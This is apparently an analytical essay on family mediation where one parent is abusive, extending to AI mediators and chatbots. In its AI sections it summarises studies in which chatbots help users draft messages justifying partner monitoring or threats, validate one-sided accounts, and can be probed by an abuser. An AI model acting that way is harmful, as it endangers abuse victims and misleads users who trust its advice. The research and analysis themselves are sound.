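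Cross argues that lawyers should describe every process neutrally and drop mediation as soon as a client seems uncomfortable, even if the lawyer doesn't understand why. If the client chooses mediation, the lawyer should connect her with a service that can help her plan for her safety. The restraint Cross asks of lawyers resembles what Bush and Folger ask of mediators, but she combines it with screening. She relies on experience and offers no figures on how often clients give in to their lawyers. Still, she identifies a weakness in rules that treat a victim's consent as sufficient, since the victim may have consented only because her lawyer seemed to expect it.

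### The duty to stop a mediation

Professional standards also cover when mediators should refuse or end a case. The 2025 family standards from the Association of Family and Conciliation Courts replace a version from 2000. They have no legal force unless a court or regulator adopts them, and some courts may still use older text. North Dakota's courts, for example, publish an earlier American Bar Association (ABA) version that took effect in 2001. The ABA's House of Delegates was due to consider the revised standards in February 2026.

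The older version asked mediators to "make a reasonable effort" to screen for abuse, according to the Stop Violence Against Women website's page *Mediation*. The stricter revision requires mediators to question each party separately and confidentially before seeking their consent to mediate, and to keep watching for abuse throughout, even if nobody reported any at the start.

Mediators must also suspend or end the mediation if they reasonably believe that a party can't take part safely and effectively, or if a party asks them to. The Association of Family and Conciliation Courts also lists circumstances in which they "should" stop, meaning that only a very strong reason would justify continuing. These include when a party withholds necessary information or uses the process to gain an advantage, and when parents are about to make an agreement that the mediator reasonably believes to be "unconscionable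 or unsafe".

The 2000 version already covered unconscionable agreements. Adding unsafe ones matters for parents like Claire, because terms that look fair can still put them in danger. The ground about gaining an advantage is too broad to apply literally, because everyone who negotiates hopes to gain one. It makes more sense as a rule against exploiting the process, for instance if Martin prolonged the sessions until Claire ran out of money.

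The general American code for mediators, from 2005, requires less. A mediator who becomes aware of domestic abuse must take appropriate steps, which may include withdrawing. But the code does not require mediators to screen for abuse, and it does not specifically require them to stop because the terms are unconscionable. A mediator who followed only that code could see Claire and Martin together without first asking either of them about violence.

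### Whether transformative mediators can comply by withdrawing

A transformative mediator can meet many of these duties without steering the parties. The mediator can end a session because Claire asks, or because she is too frightened to speak, without forming an opinion about the pension. Bush and Folger would also welcome the rules that forbid mediators to pressure people to settle and require them to say that anyone may leave at any time.

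Unconscionable agreements, which are so one-sided that a court may refuse to enforce them, are harder to deal with. To recognize one, the mediator has to evaluate the outcome, which transformative mediators try not to do. Withdrawing can also influence the outcome. For example, a mediator might announce that she will stop if Martin keeps the whole pension. If he then offers Claire a tenth of it and the session continues, the mediator has changed the terms without proposing a figure.

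The mediator could avoid this by withdrawing without explanation, but Claire might then never learn that a professional thought the deal indefensible, and Martin could ask her to sign it at home. It would be better to tell both parents at the outset that there are some agreements the mediator will not help them make. If they reach one, she can end the session and remind them both to see a lawyer before signing anything. Martin would know a limit existed, so she would still have some influence over him. But she would be deciding only what she is willing to take part in, and Claire could still make her own decision elsewhere.

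The Association of Family and Conciliation Courts also expects mediators who withdraw to end the process in a way that reduces the risk of harm, both then and afterwards. If safeguards cannot overcome the effects of abuse, mediators must help the parties explore other ways to resolve the dispute.

A mediator who continues has duties that are hard to fulfil without steering. She must structure the process so that both parties have enough information to decide, and must help them form parenting plans that protect their physical safety and psychological wellbeing. According to the commentary, a plan made after coercive control must limit opportunities for further manipulation, and ordinary co-parenting may be unsuitable. If Claire agrees to hand over the children at her own front door and nobody mentions the danger, the mediator must raise it or stop the mediation. Under these standards, a mediator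 who will do neither should not take abuse cases.

Transformative practitioners may face a further difficulty in Australia, where the Attorney-General describes family dispute resolution as "an impartial facilitative mediation process". The regulations require only reasonable professional standards, so this description probably does not exclude other approaches. But a practitioner who left bargaining power entirely to the parties would breach the duty to assess it.

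### Comparing rules is not comparing safety

The rules show who has to disclose the abuse, who can overrule the victim and what happens if she leaves. They show much less about whether she will be safe. Courts differ in speed and cost, and police in how well they enforce protective orders. An exemption from mediation that is easy to get may do little for a parent who then waits a year for a hearing she can't afford.

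Victims also don't always use their exemptions from compulsory mediation. A Queensland University of Technology briefing paper (QUT, 2022) reports that Australian women whose child's father had physically hurt them were three times as likely to use mediation as women who had experienced no physical or emotional abuse. This does not mean that most victims prefer mediation, because many couples without abuse probably settle matters on their own. Many people see mediation as cheaper and quicker than court. According to QUT, models designed to account for gendered power imbalances have best supported women's participation and later safety, so the design of the service may matter as much as the right to avoid it.

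Official case counts would not settle the comparison either. An English count based on accepted exemptions would include mostly documented abuse, while an Australian count could include cases in which a registrar relied on a parent's affidavit. A strict ban might reduce the number of recorded abuse cases in mediation by sending victims to court or leading them to hide the abuse. If Claire can't afford a hearing and knows she will lose the mediator if she reports violence, she has a strong reason to answer no to every question.

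## AI systems as mediators and advisers in unequal relationships

Claire may ask a chatbot about the pension long before she meets a mediator, and the rules that bind mediators don't cover that conversation. How much an AI system can learn about her situation depends on its role. If it mediates, it receives messages from both Claire and Martin. If it assists a human mediator, the mediator can check its conclusions against what happens in the session. If it advises Martin alone, it has only his account of Claire. Researchers have studied all three roles, but nearly all the evidence about abuse concerns AI systems that advise one person.

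### AI as the mediator

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) had 164 people play an online seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey. The buyer wanted a refund, the seller thought the buyer had misread the listing, and each had posted a bad review of the other. GPT-4o, an older language model, always played the buyer. An August 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-5 mediated 55 of the disputes, untrained people recruited online mediated 50, and 59 had no mediator.

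The AI mediator's messages calmed the sellers, whose negative emotion averaged 0.24 before the messages and 0.18 afterwards on a scale from zero to one. The human mediators' messages made no significant difference. The AI suggested trade-offs after 38% of the parties' messages, compared with 7% for the human mediators. A party walked away in 47% of the disputes with an AI mediator, 58% of those with a human mediator and 54% of those with none, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

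Nobody in this experiment had reason to fear the other party, and the researchers did not vary the parties' power. Their measure of emotion would also be unreliable for detecting fear. Another language model rated the emotion in each message, and when the researchers compared its ratings of 50 messages with people's ratings, they agreed moderately on anger and not at all on fear. If a mediator made Claire sound calmer, it might only have led her to say less.

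The scoring raises a further problem. Each party divided 100 points among the issues according to how much they cared about them. A party's score was

U = Σ wᵢ × ℓᵢ

where wᵢ is the number of points the party put on an issue and ℓᵢ, between zero and one, is how fully they got what they wanted on it. The AI mediator seemed to produce higher combined scores than the human mediators when the parties cared about different things, although this result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

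Suppose Claire dreads Martin's temper. She gives 70 points to calm handovers of the children and 30 to getting half the pension. Martin gives 90 points to keeping the whole pension and 10 to being free to behave as he likes at handovers. If he keeps the pension and promises to be calm, she scores 70 and he scores 90, a total of 160. If he promises to be calm and they split the pension, she scores 100 and he scores perhaps 45, a total of 145. The method ranks the first deal higher, although Claire gives up her half of the pension to get Martin to stop frightening her. Walking away from the negotiation scores zero for both, even if it is her safest option.

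An AI mediator that looks for trades between stated preferences will treat a preference that comes from fear like any other. This isn't a criticism of Hale and Gratch's experiment as a study of refunds. They instructed their mediator to be neutral and to guide the parties to a voluntary agreement, but found that it leaned toward evaluative mediation, in which the mediator suggests solutions. It was therefore not a non-directive mediator, and its results are weak evidence of how one would perform.

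Other experiments are further from Claire's situation. *From Moderation to Mediation* (2025) used simulated users to test whether language models could judge and steer online flame wars, and found the models promising but uneven. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025), language models played the people in legal disputes while the researchers varied the cause of the dispute and the mediator's expertise. Simulations like these are cheap and put nobody at risk, but they don't reproduce the position of someone who has to go home with the other party.

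*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment on groups with unequal power. Researchers put a junior participant with a minority opinion in a group with three others, and used rank and control over rewards to press the junior to comply. They tested an AI that offered counterarguments and one that relayed the junior's views anonymously. Anonymity could make the junior feel safer, but it could also reduce their influence and their sense that the argument was their own. Speaking in their own name could preserve both, but could also feel less safe.

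This trade-off is harder for mediators of abuse cases, because anonymity depends on having many participants and these disputes have only two. If the AI asks about the pension, Martin knows that Claire might have wanted it to. None of these experiments paired a participant with someone they feared, so there is no direct evidence on whether an AI mediator would protect Claire, expose her or make no difference.

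Because such systems are cheap, courts may adopt them before that evidence exists. In *Pressing Questions for the Use of AI in ADR*, Sullivan, Shack and Henry of Resolution Systems Institute worry about a two-tier system in which people with money get a human mediator and everyone else gets a standardized AI process. They also point out that AI tools do not by themselves correct an imbalance of power. A party who knows how to question a chatbot and knows enough law to notice its mistakes will gain more from it than one who doesn't. Skilled mediators may emphasize settlement in one case and the relationship in the next, but an AI system trained on one model of mediation may not adapt this way.

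### AI as the mediator's assistant

An AI system could leave the mediating to a person and help with preparation, note-taking or screening. In *MedAIting with the Mediators*, Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 professional mediators, 16 in the United States and five in the United Arab Emirates, about where such help would be useful. The mediators averaged 13.6 years of experience, and seven handled family or divorce disputes. Sixteen of the 21 were interested in an AI co-mediator that would support a session without taking it over.

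Some mediators wanted AI to say things they felt unable to say themselves. Sophie, a divorce mediator, thought she could not tell clients that they were overestimating their chances in court, but that an AI could give them a probability. But in one of Lina's cases, an AI suggested a settlement figure, the parties fixed on it, and the negotiation stalled.

The researchers then imagined an AI agent for each of three difficult cases from the interviews, but did not build or test the agents. A planning agent would agree a strategy with the mediators beforehand and alert them privately if they departed from it. A visualization agent would display each party's position on a screen and suggest terms that both might accept. A screening agent would interview the parties separately, study their records, voices and facial expressions, and tell the mediator to stop if the risk of partner violence passed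 a threshold.

The screening agent was introduced in the case of Ana, a divorce mediator who sometimes accepts clients who have suffered domestic violence if they clearly want to proceed and she thinks mediation can be done safely. Some of these clients knowingly give up money they might win in court because they want to end the marriage quickly. If the agent correctly detected violence and stopped the mediation, it could block the quick divorce such a client had chosen. Ana could try to overrule the agent, but under the 2025 American family standards she might have to explain why its warning had not given her reason to stop.

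The agent could also misjudge the parties. A practiced abuser may be calm and articulate while a traumatized victim is incoherent or hostile, so software that looks for signs of distress could mark the abuser as cooperative and the victim as unstable. Garcia Ayala and colleagues note that existing tools for detecting partner violence can find as few as 30% of cases. They assumed their imagined agent would perform better, but it still ran into both problems.

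One of the mediators, Ivy, had a half-hour session that seemed to go well. Afterwards the husband messaged her to say that his wife was verbally abusive and that they could not mediate together. Ivy would not have known otherwise. An AI system analyzing the session might also have missed it, and the husband might not have confided in it.

Garcia Ayala and colleagues call their main conclusion the "prioritization challenge". An agent has to prioritize the values of the mediator, a co-mediator, the parties, the institution or the paying client, and "any decision will misalign with at least one stakeholder". They cite Bush for one such conflict. A facilitative mediator may give more weight to protecting the parties and to fairness, while a transformative mediator may give more to self-determination, so an agent built for one will serve the other badly.

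This conclusion comes from reasoning about imagined designs, not from watching mediators use them. It also applies to human mediators, since one who gives Claire extra time to think will annoy Martin. Software changes who makes the choice and when. A developer may set the priorities long before Claire's case begins and apply them to thousands of couples, and the mediator may be unable to see them. Commercial pressure could also influence these priorities. Garcia Ayala and colleagues warn that if a company charges for each agreement reached, its agent may come to favor whichever party decides quickly. Such an agent would not treat it as a problem when Claire says "That's fine" before the mediator has finished the question.

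The researchers finally suggest a smaller role, in which the mediator asks the system whether a session shows evidence of coercion and then decides what to do. This would keep a person responsible, and the system might catch a hint of abuse that a busy mediator missed. But a transcript would not show a threatening gesture, so a report of no coercion could falsely reassure the mediator.

Software may do better when it assesses risk from other information. According to Legal Futures' *“No vision” on use of AI by family justice system*, academics developed a machine-learning method of assessing domestic abuse risk that outperformed the standard police protocol. The same article reports that models that used local authority data to identify children at risk did not perform well, so a method that works with one set of records may not work with another.

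### AI as one person's adviser

People already use general-purpose chatbots for help with legal disputes. *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, from the legal charity JUSTICE, describes a survey of 3,287 people that the charity and the Administrative Fairness Lab carried out between December 2025 and January 2026. Of the 1,428 who had been in a legal dispute in the previous two years, 233 (about one in six) had used a chatbot for help with it. The share was 26% among people aged 18 to 24 and 10% among those aged 55 to 64.

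Only 6% of chatbot users relied on the chatbot alone. The average user consulted 3.7 sources of help, compared with 1.9 for non-users, but users were less likely to have seen a solicitor (34% against 45%). They were also more likely to be men and to have jobs. If the same holds in divorce, Martin is more likely than Claire to have used a chatbot before mediation.

Seventy-seven users shared their chatbot conversations. Many wanted the law explained or help with a letter, and some wanted comfort. One group told the chatbot that they felt "lost and powerless", and one person with a possible medical negligence claim asked whether it agreed with their view of what had happened. JUSTICE is concerned that chatbots trained to be friendly and validating make more mistakes and reinforce false beliefs, so someone who wants both sympathy and legal advice may get worse advice. The researchers have not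 yet assessed how good the replies were. The disputes ranged from faulty goods to family law, and people chose which conversations to share, so the data can't show how often abused parents ask for help or what they are told.

Validating a user is especially risky when a chatbot has heard only one side of a dispute. Hilborne (2026), in *Family law AI tools “could make conflict worse”*, reports a warning from Natalie Byrom, who wrote a study of privately owned technology in the family courts for the Nuffield Family Justice Observatory. Byrom fears that chatbots will make parents who were acting in good faith stubborn by agreeing with them. Chatbots may also affirm domestic abusers and help them produce large numbers of plausible court documents, allowing the abusers to use litigation as a weapon. She notes that people who get bad advice from a general chatbot before going to court currently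 have no redress. Her account gives good reasons to expect these harms but no figures on how often they happen.

Family Law's *Family Mediation Council warns separating couples against relying on AI* reports the council's advice not to depend on AI for decisions about divorce. Other organizations are building AI tools for these couples, and Coram (2025) describes two from the relationship charity Relate. One suggests clearer and more empathetic wording for a parent's message to a former partner, and the other explains how the child may see the situation. Both could help parents in ordinary disputes. But gentler wording may also make a refusal from Claire easier to ignore, and it could hide a threat in Martin's message from everyone except her.

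### The British government's chatbot

The Ministry of Justice is developing a chatbot for parents who disagree about their children, as Legal Futures' *From dispute resolution to listing* reported in August 2025. According to the ministry's *Justice Chatbots* page, the chatbot draws on official guidance and tells users about alternatives to court, which could reduce unnecessary applications. The page lists the ministry's work on public chatbots under a "scan" phase, meaning the ministry is still exploring the idea.

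The chatbot apparently remained in development in spring 2026. The Ministry of Justice's technical listing *family-law-chatbot-dev* shows a development version running at the start of May. Two weeks later, the ministry's *Families spared time and money during separation thanks to Government action* announced two other online tools but did not mention the chatbot. One tool helps parents plan arrangements for their children, and the other directs them to a suitable way of settling their dispute.

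Neither the project page nor the announcement describes any provision for abuse, but both are short, so the tools may well contain some. Such provision matters because the chatbot is meant to steer parents away from unnecessary court cases, and an abused parent may need to go to court. Asking about abuse would let the chatbot tell her about the domestic abuse exemption before she applies, when it might otherwise send her to the usual meeting with a mediator.

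### Answers to people who describe an abusive partner

The most detailed test of chatbots' advice to survivors used models that are now old. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and two chatbots designed for survivors, Ruth and Aimee, on real and adapted questions about partners who used phones, accounts or trackers to control someone. The researchers instructed the two general models to put the user's safety first, so an ordinary user might have received worse answers.

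Experts found fault with 86% of the 268 answers they rated. Some advice was useless, such as installing a VPN, which hides a user's internet address, to deal with spyware already on the phone. More seriously, many answers did not warn that changing a password or removing a tracker could alert and provoke the abuser, or mention that the user might want to preserve evidence first. Experts rated 54% of GPT-4o's answers unsafe. Aimee had the worst rate, 74%, and overall the specialized chatbots did no better than the general ones.

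Bush and Folger's warning about retaliation applies here. Advice to lock Martin out of an account may be technically correct and still put Claire in danger that evening. The researchers also surveyed 114 survivors, and some raised the same concern about escalation. Others found the answers overwhelmingly long or could not afford the recommended measures.

Newer models have given better answers to a different kind of request. In *Same violence, different answer*, Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026) tested seven widely used systems in June 2026. This is the most recent evidence, though companies have released newer models since. In the scenario, a woman writes that her boyfriend wants to see her location and became upset when she refused. She has decided she was wrong and asks for help with a letter that apologizes, accepts the tracking and takes all the blame. The researchers varied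 his stated reasons and his distress, translated the request into nine languages and collected 3,528 replies.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 always declined to write the letter. They also nearly always identified the tracking as control, challenged the woman's self-blame and affirmed her right to decide. The other five systems were inconsistent, and the language of the request made a large difference.

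| Language | Replies declining outright, all seven systems | Replies declining outright, the five inconsistent systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hebrew | 83% | 76% |
| English | 79% | 70% |
| Catalan | 72% | 61% |
| Russian | 68% | 55% |
| French | 66% | 52% |
| Arabic | 64% | 50% |
| Spanish | 62% | 47% |
| Hindi | 54% | 36% |
| Chinese | 43% | 20% |

Chinese came last and Catalan did better than Spanish, so the amount of text available in a language does not explain this pattern. The two Chinese-built systems did worst in Chinese. One of them, DeepSeek, declined in 84% of cases in English and 2% in Chinese. Lyu and colleagues could not tell whether this was because its developers had done less safety training in Chinese. A sympathetic excuse for the boyfriend made some systems less likely to recognize control in certain languages, but replies became more protective in all nine languages when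 the woman described him as more distressed.

The scoring follows the standard of an advocate for abused women and rates an outright refusal to write the letter highest. A transformative mediator might object that the woman has made a decision and the system is overruling it. Lyu and colleagues answer that a reply that identifies the control and affirms her right to decide makes her freer to choose, including to reject the system's view. That answer is persuasive about the conversation itself, but she can still write the letter on her own, and if her boyfriend expects it tonight, a refusal may leave her with less help and in the same danger. The researchers measured single replies to one scripted request and did not consult survivors, so they can show which systems met their standard but not which ones made anyone safer.

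Access is also uneven. The two systems that did best had tight limits on free use, while DeepSeek and Qwen, which gave way most in Chinese, allowed much more. A woman who needs to return many times and cannot pay may end up with weaker protection.

### Answers to people who are controlling

*The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026), by the same researchers, examined the other side of such relationships. It tested six models available in December 2025 with requests for messages justifying digital abuse, such as monitoring or threats. The requests made clear that the other person had not consented or was resisting. Four of the models almost never refused, while the other two refused more than nine times in ten.

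Two AI systems were more lenient when the victim was a partner. The researchers wrote 300 pairs of requests that were identical except that one described the victim as, for instance, a wife and the other as a stranger. One system complied about four times as often when the victim was a partner, and the other about eleven times as often. The researchers chose many of these requests because similar ones had already succeeded, so the ratios don't measure how often the systems comply in general, but they show that both treated the same conduct as more acceptable within a relationship. Feminist critics have long accused courts and police of the same leniency.

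When the researchers added a short note explaining that European law treats such conduct as violence, all six systems refused nearly every request. When the researchers instead criticized a reply afterwards, the system would acknowledge the harm but usually comply again if they repeated the request in a new conversation.

Abuse may be harder to recognize in real users' requests. The test requests stated that the victim objected, whereas Martin would probably describe himself as a reasonable man with a difficult former wife. A system that refuses every open request to justify abuse might still help him write a polite message pressing Claire to give up the school week. Even with less disguised requests, all four of the older models that Prakash and colleagues tested could help people whose questions suggested that they wanted to monitor a partner, and the two chatbots built for survivors answered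 about two thirds of such questions.

Nobody knows how many abusers use chatbots in this way. *Invisible No More* (McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) maps what is known about chatbots and violence against women and girls. It distinguishes chatbots that begin abusive exchanges, help users commit abuse, act out abuse in role play, or make abuse seem normal by agreeing with abusive views. An adviser that endorses Martin's account of his marriage could make abuse seem normal even if nobody asks it for help with abuse.

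McGlynn and colleagues searched more than 2,300 studies and found only 12 on the subject. Half of those concerned a single companion chatbot, Replika, and nine used data from 2023 or earlier. They also found four recent policy reports describing harm that had already happened. This evidence shows that the danger is real, but not how common it is or whether newer models have reduced it. Refusal rates won't settle those two questions either, because a man whose request is refused by one system can try another.

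## When an AI that supports party choice should intervene

Suppose Claire and Martin use an AI mediator. Each types on their own phone, both can read the shared conversation, and the AI can write to either of them privately. Martin proposes that the children spend school nights with him and that he keep his whole pension. The AI asks Claire what she thinks. She wrote earlier that the children sleep better at her house, but she replies, "Whatever he wants is fine."

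She may mean it, because she is exhausted and would give up a lot to finish the divorce. She may not know what the pension is worth. She may be afraid of Martin, or he may have her phone and be typing the reply. The AI receives the same five words in each case, and its designers have to decide in advance how it should respond.

### Three policies for the same reply

Under the first policy, the AI only supports the parties' choices. Like a transformative mediator, it would repeat both of Claire's remarks and ask what she would like to do. If she wrote "I said it's fine", it would draw up the agreement. Bush and Folger's warning about retaliation supports this policy, since the AI at least doesn't coax a frightened parent into a fight.

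But the AI can't be sure whose choice it is supporting. A human mediator who sits with the couple can see that Claire is speaking, even if Martin controls what she says with a look, but the AI can verify only that the messages came from her account. If Martin has her phone, he can accept his own terms in her name, and the AI will then produce a record showing that she agreed.

Under the second policy, the AI would protect the weaker party's interests. It would notice that Claire had conceded everything, tell her that she may have a claim to part of the pension, and propose a more even split to both parents. This would help her if she were merely uninformed or shy about asking.

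The AI would first have to work out from what the parents wrote which of them was weaker. Suppose Martin has spent a week telling it privately that Claire screams at him and that he dreads seeing her, while Claire has told it nothing. On that evidence, Martin is the weaker party and the AI should take his side. But both parents would have a reason to present themselves as the victim, and a woman who has learned to keep quiet may make her case badly.

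This policy would also apply one developer's idea of a fair divorce to every couple who used the system. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* raises this worry more generally, saying that the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if it trained its models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society.

Under the third policy, the AI intervenes only when the conditions for a free choice seem to be missing. Claire must know roughly what she is giving up, be able to refuse without Martin punishing her, and be the person typing. If any of these conditions seemed to be missing, the AI would delay drawing up the agreement and ask her about it privately. If she answered that she had read the pension statement and wanted the divorce over by summer, it would accept terms that a judge might think poor. If she had never seen a statement,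 it would tell her how to get one. If she was afraid, it would stop treating her messages as consent.

The weakness of this policy is that everyone who divorces is under pressure, so a designer who dislikes lopsided agreements can always find a missing condition for free choice. The parent who conceded was probably tired, sad or anxious to please. The AI would then be protecting her interests while claiming only to check that she chose freely. One test is whether Claire can explain her concession and have the AI accept it unchanged. If the AI keeps asking until she takes something back, it is bargaining for her rather than checking that she chose freely.

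The third policy can also fail to protect a parent who is under someone's control, because she may say that she is perfectly free. It still seems the most defensible of the three, since it is the only one that treats contented, uninformed and frightened parents differently. But nobody has tested these policies against each other with real couples.

### How an AI mediator's position differs

An AI system often hears from only one parent. If Claire consults it alone, it does not owe Martin a mediator's impartiality and can freely tell her about pensions, exemptions from mediation and places to get help. But it should be slow to call Martin an abuser, because it has not heard from him. If Martin consults it alone, Claire is the one who might get hurt, and the AI should take care before helping him write a message that presses her to agree.

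The AI also can't see who else is reading, whereas a human mediator can close a door and speak to Claire alone. *Ethical Implications of AI‐Driven Chatbots in Domestic Violence Support* (Mielismäki and Husso, 2025) draws on interviews in Finland with 25 survivors, domestic violence professionals and criminal justice experts. One professional recalled a case in which investigators eventually found cameras in every room of a home, and asked how a chatbot could verify something like that. This is a reason for the AI to limit what it displays, because the abuser may see a message that mentions abuse. But an AI that can't tell whether Claire is alone also has less reason than a human mediator to take her at her word and treat "fine" as consent.

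Both parents may use the same system, and some will share an account. If Claire asks on Monday how to leave Martin and the system stores her question, the answers Martin gets on Tuesday may reflect it. Even with separate accounts, if an AI mediator becomes more cautious in the shared conversation just after talking privately with Claire, Martin may infer that she disclosed something. It would be better for the mediator to ask both parents the same private questions in every case, at a fixed point, so that nobody can infer anything from being asked.

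An AI system's mistakes can also affect far more people than a human mediator's. A mediator who misreads short answers does so only with their own clients, and a colleague may read them correctly. If an AI system fails to recognize fear expressed in a particular language or dialect, it will fail with everyone who speaks that way. An abuser can also practice on it. Martin could open an account, play both parts to find out which phrases lead the AI to stop, and then tell Claire to avoid them. The scale of such errors is a reason for restraint with drastic steps, because a bad rule could produce thousands of false accusations. It is a much weaker objection to minor steps, and when developers correct an error, they correct it for everyone.

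Some of the people Mielismäki and Husso interviewed in 2023 thought that a machine had advantages of its own. A criminal justice expert said it would remember to ask every question, which a police officer may not do on a busy weekend. A survivor thought that people avoid hearing about violence to protect themselves and that an AI has no such need. Both points favor asking, but they are expectations about chatbots in general, and the researchers did not test a system.

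### Disclosing abuse on a phone someone else may read

Designers of chatbots for survivors have had to deal with the problem of the unseen reader from the start. *From needs assessment to usability testing* (2025) describes one such chatbot, AinoAid, which a European research project built to explain abuse and direct people to help. The researchers interviewed 80 women survivors in Austria, Finland, France, Germany and Spain about what they would want from it.

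The women wanted it to begin with open questions, avoid the word "violence" and explore the situation gradually. One of them said, "Point out, but don't push!" An AI mediator that followed this advice might ask Claire what usually happens when she and Martin disagree. This question would also look harmless if Martin read it.

Research on screening, however, favors a list of specific acts, as in the MASIC. A list that asks about strangling and forced sex is also about the worst thing Martin could find on Claire's phone. A sensible compromise would be to start with an open question and use the list only after Claire confirms that she is alone and that nobody else can get into her device. She might be wrong about the device, or Martin might be the one answering, so where possible she should complete the list in person or on a computer he has never touched. Nobody seems to have tested this sequence.

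AinoAid requires no registration. An always-visible quick exit button switches the screen to Google, and the site advises people to use a secure device, browse privately and clear their history. These measures would help if Martin walked into the room or looked through the browser later, but they would not stop spyware from recording the screen. Some of the women suggested making the chatbot available in public places such as bars, which they thought could be safer than home.

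Deciding where to store the conversation is harder. Chayn, an organization that has worked on technology and gender-based violence since 2013, consulted 70 survivors from more than 20 countries for a tool that helps people write letters about their cases. The tool saves data only on the user's device, and the user can edit the letter and decide who sees it. This protects against a leak from Chayn's servers, but the device is where a controlling partner would look. AinoAid instead stores conversations on servers in the European Union after software removes personal details.

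Many survivors insisted that a chatbot leave no trace, while some wanted it to save their account, or photographs of injuries, so that they would not have to explain everything again to a doctor or lawyer. No single setting would suit all of them, so the AI could keep nothing by default and let Claire choose to send a copy somewhere Martin can't reach.

The AinoAid team also tried to stop abusers from using the chatbot against their victims. The chatbot avoids giving instructions that could increase the risk to survivors, takes a clear position against violence and directs people who are violent to services that might help them stop. An AI mediator would need similar limits on what it told either parent in private, because the parent who says they are afraid may not be the one in danger.

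In a later survey, 669 people in Germany gave AinoAid its highest ratings for perceived safety. They came from a commercial panel that rewards members for answering surveys, so the result shows that members of the public felt safe using AinoAid, not that it would be safe for someone with spyware on her phone. The researchers' conclusion that AinoAid "functions as a safe" gateway to protection goes further than their evidence.

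AI mediators will still need to ask about abuse even if they get better at recognizing it. *Can Chatbots Help Prevent Intimate Partner Violence?* (Mendelson, 2026) summarizes a review of 40 works on chatbots and partner or sexual violence. Advanced models were generally good at identifying signs of abuse and directing people to support, but much worse when people described the abuse indirectly. "Whatever he wants is fine" does not describe abuse even indirectly. An AI mediator that waited for Claire to write something it recognized as abuse would probably not ask before the agreement was finished.

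### From a private question to a police report

The AI has several options between drawing up the agreement and calling the police. They differ in how much harm they do when nothing is wrong and in how easy they are to reverse.

| Step | What it could mean for Claire | Cost if she is not being abused | Can anyone undo it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ask privately | The AI asks each parent how the plan would work for them | A few minutes | Yes, unless someone else reads the answer |
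| Give information | It tells both parents how to get a pension valued | A little reading | Yes, she can ignore it |
| Slow down | It waits a week before drawing up any agreement | A week's delay | Yes, apart from the lost time |
| Separate the parties | It closes the shared conversation and carries proposals between them | Less chance for the parents to understand each other | Mostly, though Martin may wonder why |
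| Decline to continue | It stops mediating | The loss of a cheap service | Partly, since another mediator may take the case |
| Refer | With her consent, it passes her account to a lawyer, advocate or human mediator | Another wait, and another stranger who knows her business | Partly, since the recipient now knows |
| Alert others | It contacts the police or child protection without her consent | An investigation of an innocent family | No |

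Referral appears late in the table because it means handing over Claire's account. A telephone number is only information, so the AI can give one to everyone at the beginning. If the AI declines a case, it should offer somewhere else to go.

The order would change if Martin were monitoring her phone. A private question might then be more dangerous than a delay, because he could read her answer but would learn nothing from a week's wait that applied to every couple. This is a good reason to build a pause into the ordinary process, though a parent who urgently needs money for rent should have some way to shorten it.

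Alerting others differs from the other interventions because Claire loses control of what follows. Some of the survivors whom Mielismäki and Husso interviewed feared this. One said that a church deacon was the only person she dared approach, because the authorities record everything and she was afraid they would take her children. If women like her learn that an AI mediator may alert others, they will stop confiding in it, and it will protect fewer people.

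Professionals in the same study raised the serious objection that repeated violence often involves children, who have not chosen to keep quiet, and that an anonymous conversation leaves no case record and nobody responsible for what happens next. Mielismäki and Husso cite Finnish statistics in which children had repeatedly been exposed to violence in 65% of cases where it recurred. An exception for an immediate threat to someone's life seems justified. It should involve a person who can check the facts, and if possible Claire should know before the police arrive at Martin's, because he will probably guess who told them.

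AI companies already take this last step in some cases. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but it gave no baseline for judging that number (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). It also gave no breakdown, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), so we cannot tell how many cases involved partners or how many referrals were mistaken.

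OpenAI also announced that ChatGPT would share potentially dangerous information more cautiously after warning signs of violence, and could end conversations in which someone was fixating on violence. A man who wrote about killing his wife might trigger these measures, but Martin would not if he only asked for help with a reasonable-sounding custody proposal, and nothing in Claire's reply would either.

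### How much a warning sign can justify

An AI mediator might analyze the conversation and flag couples who show signs of abuse, such as one parent repeatedly giving way. Suppose its test catches 80% of abusive relationships and wrongly flags 10% of the others. These figures and the two rates of abuse below are invented, but they show how much the results depend on who uses the system.

| Among 1,000 couples | If 15% are abusive | If 2% are abusive |
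| --- | --- | --- |
| Abusive relationships | 150 | 20 |
| Abusive relationships the test flags | 120 | 16 |
| Abusive relationships the test misses | 30 | 4 |
| Other couples the test flags | 85 | 98 |
| All flags | 205 | 114 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 59% | 14% |

The test is equally accurate in both columns. In the second, most flags are wrong simply because there are so many more couples who can set one off by mistake. If p is the share of relationships that are abusive, s the share of those that the test catches and f the share of the others that it flags, then the probability that a flagged couple's relationship is abusive is

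P = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

Whether 14% is enough depends on what the AI does next. Let g be the good a step does when the relationship is abusive, and c the harm it does when it is not. The step is worth taking when P × g > (1 − P) × c, or equivalently, when P > c / (c + g).

A careful private question does little harm to an ordinary couple and may do a lot of good for a frightened parent. If c is 1 and g is 20, the AI should ask whenever P is above about 5%, so a flag is enough reason to ask even when only 2% of relationships are abusive. If the AI instead tells both parents that Martin appears to be abusing Claire, and he isn't, it has insulted him, perhaps wrecked the negotiation and damaged the children's chance of having parents who can talk to each other. With c at 30 and g at 10, P would have to be above 75% to justify telling them, and even the flags in the first column don't raise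 it that high.

Accusing Martin might be wrong even with better evidence. If he is abusive, he may punish Claire for the accusation, in which case g is negative and making it is wrong however certain the AI is. The danger to Claire if the flag is right is a stronger reason for discretion than the insult to Martin if it is wrong.

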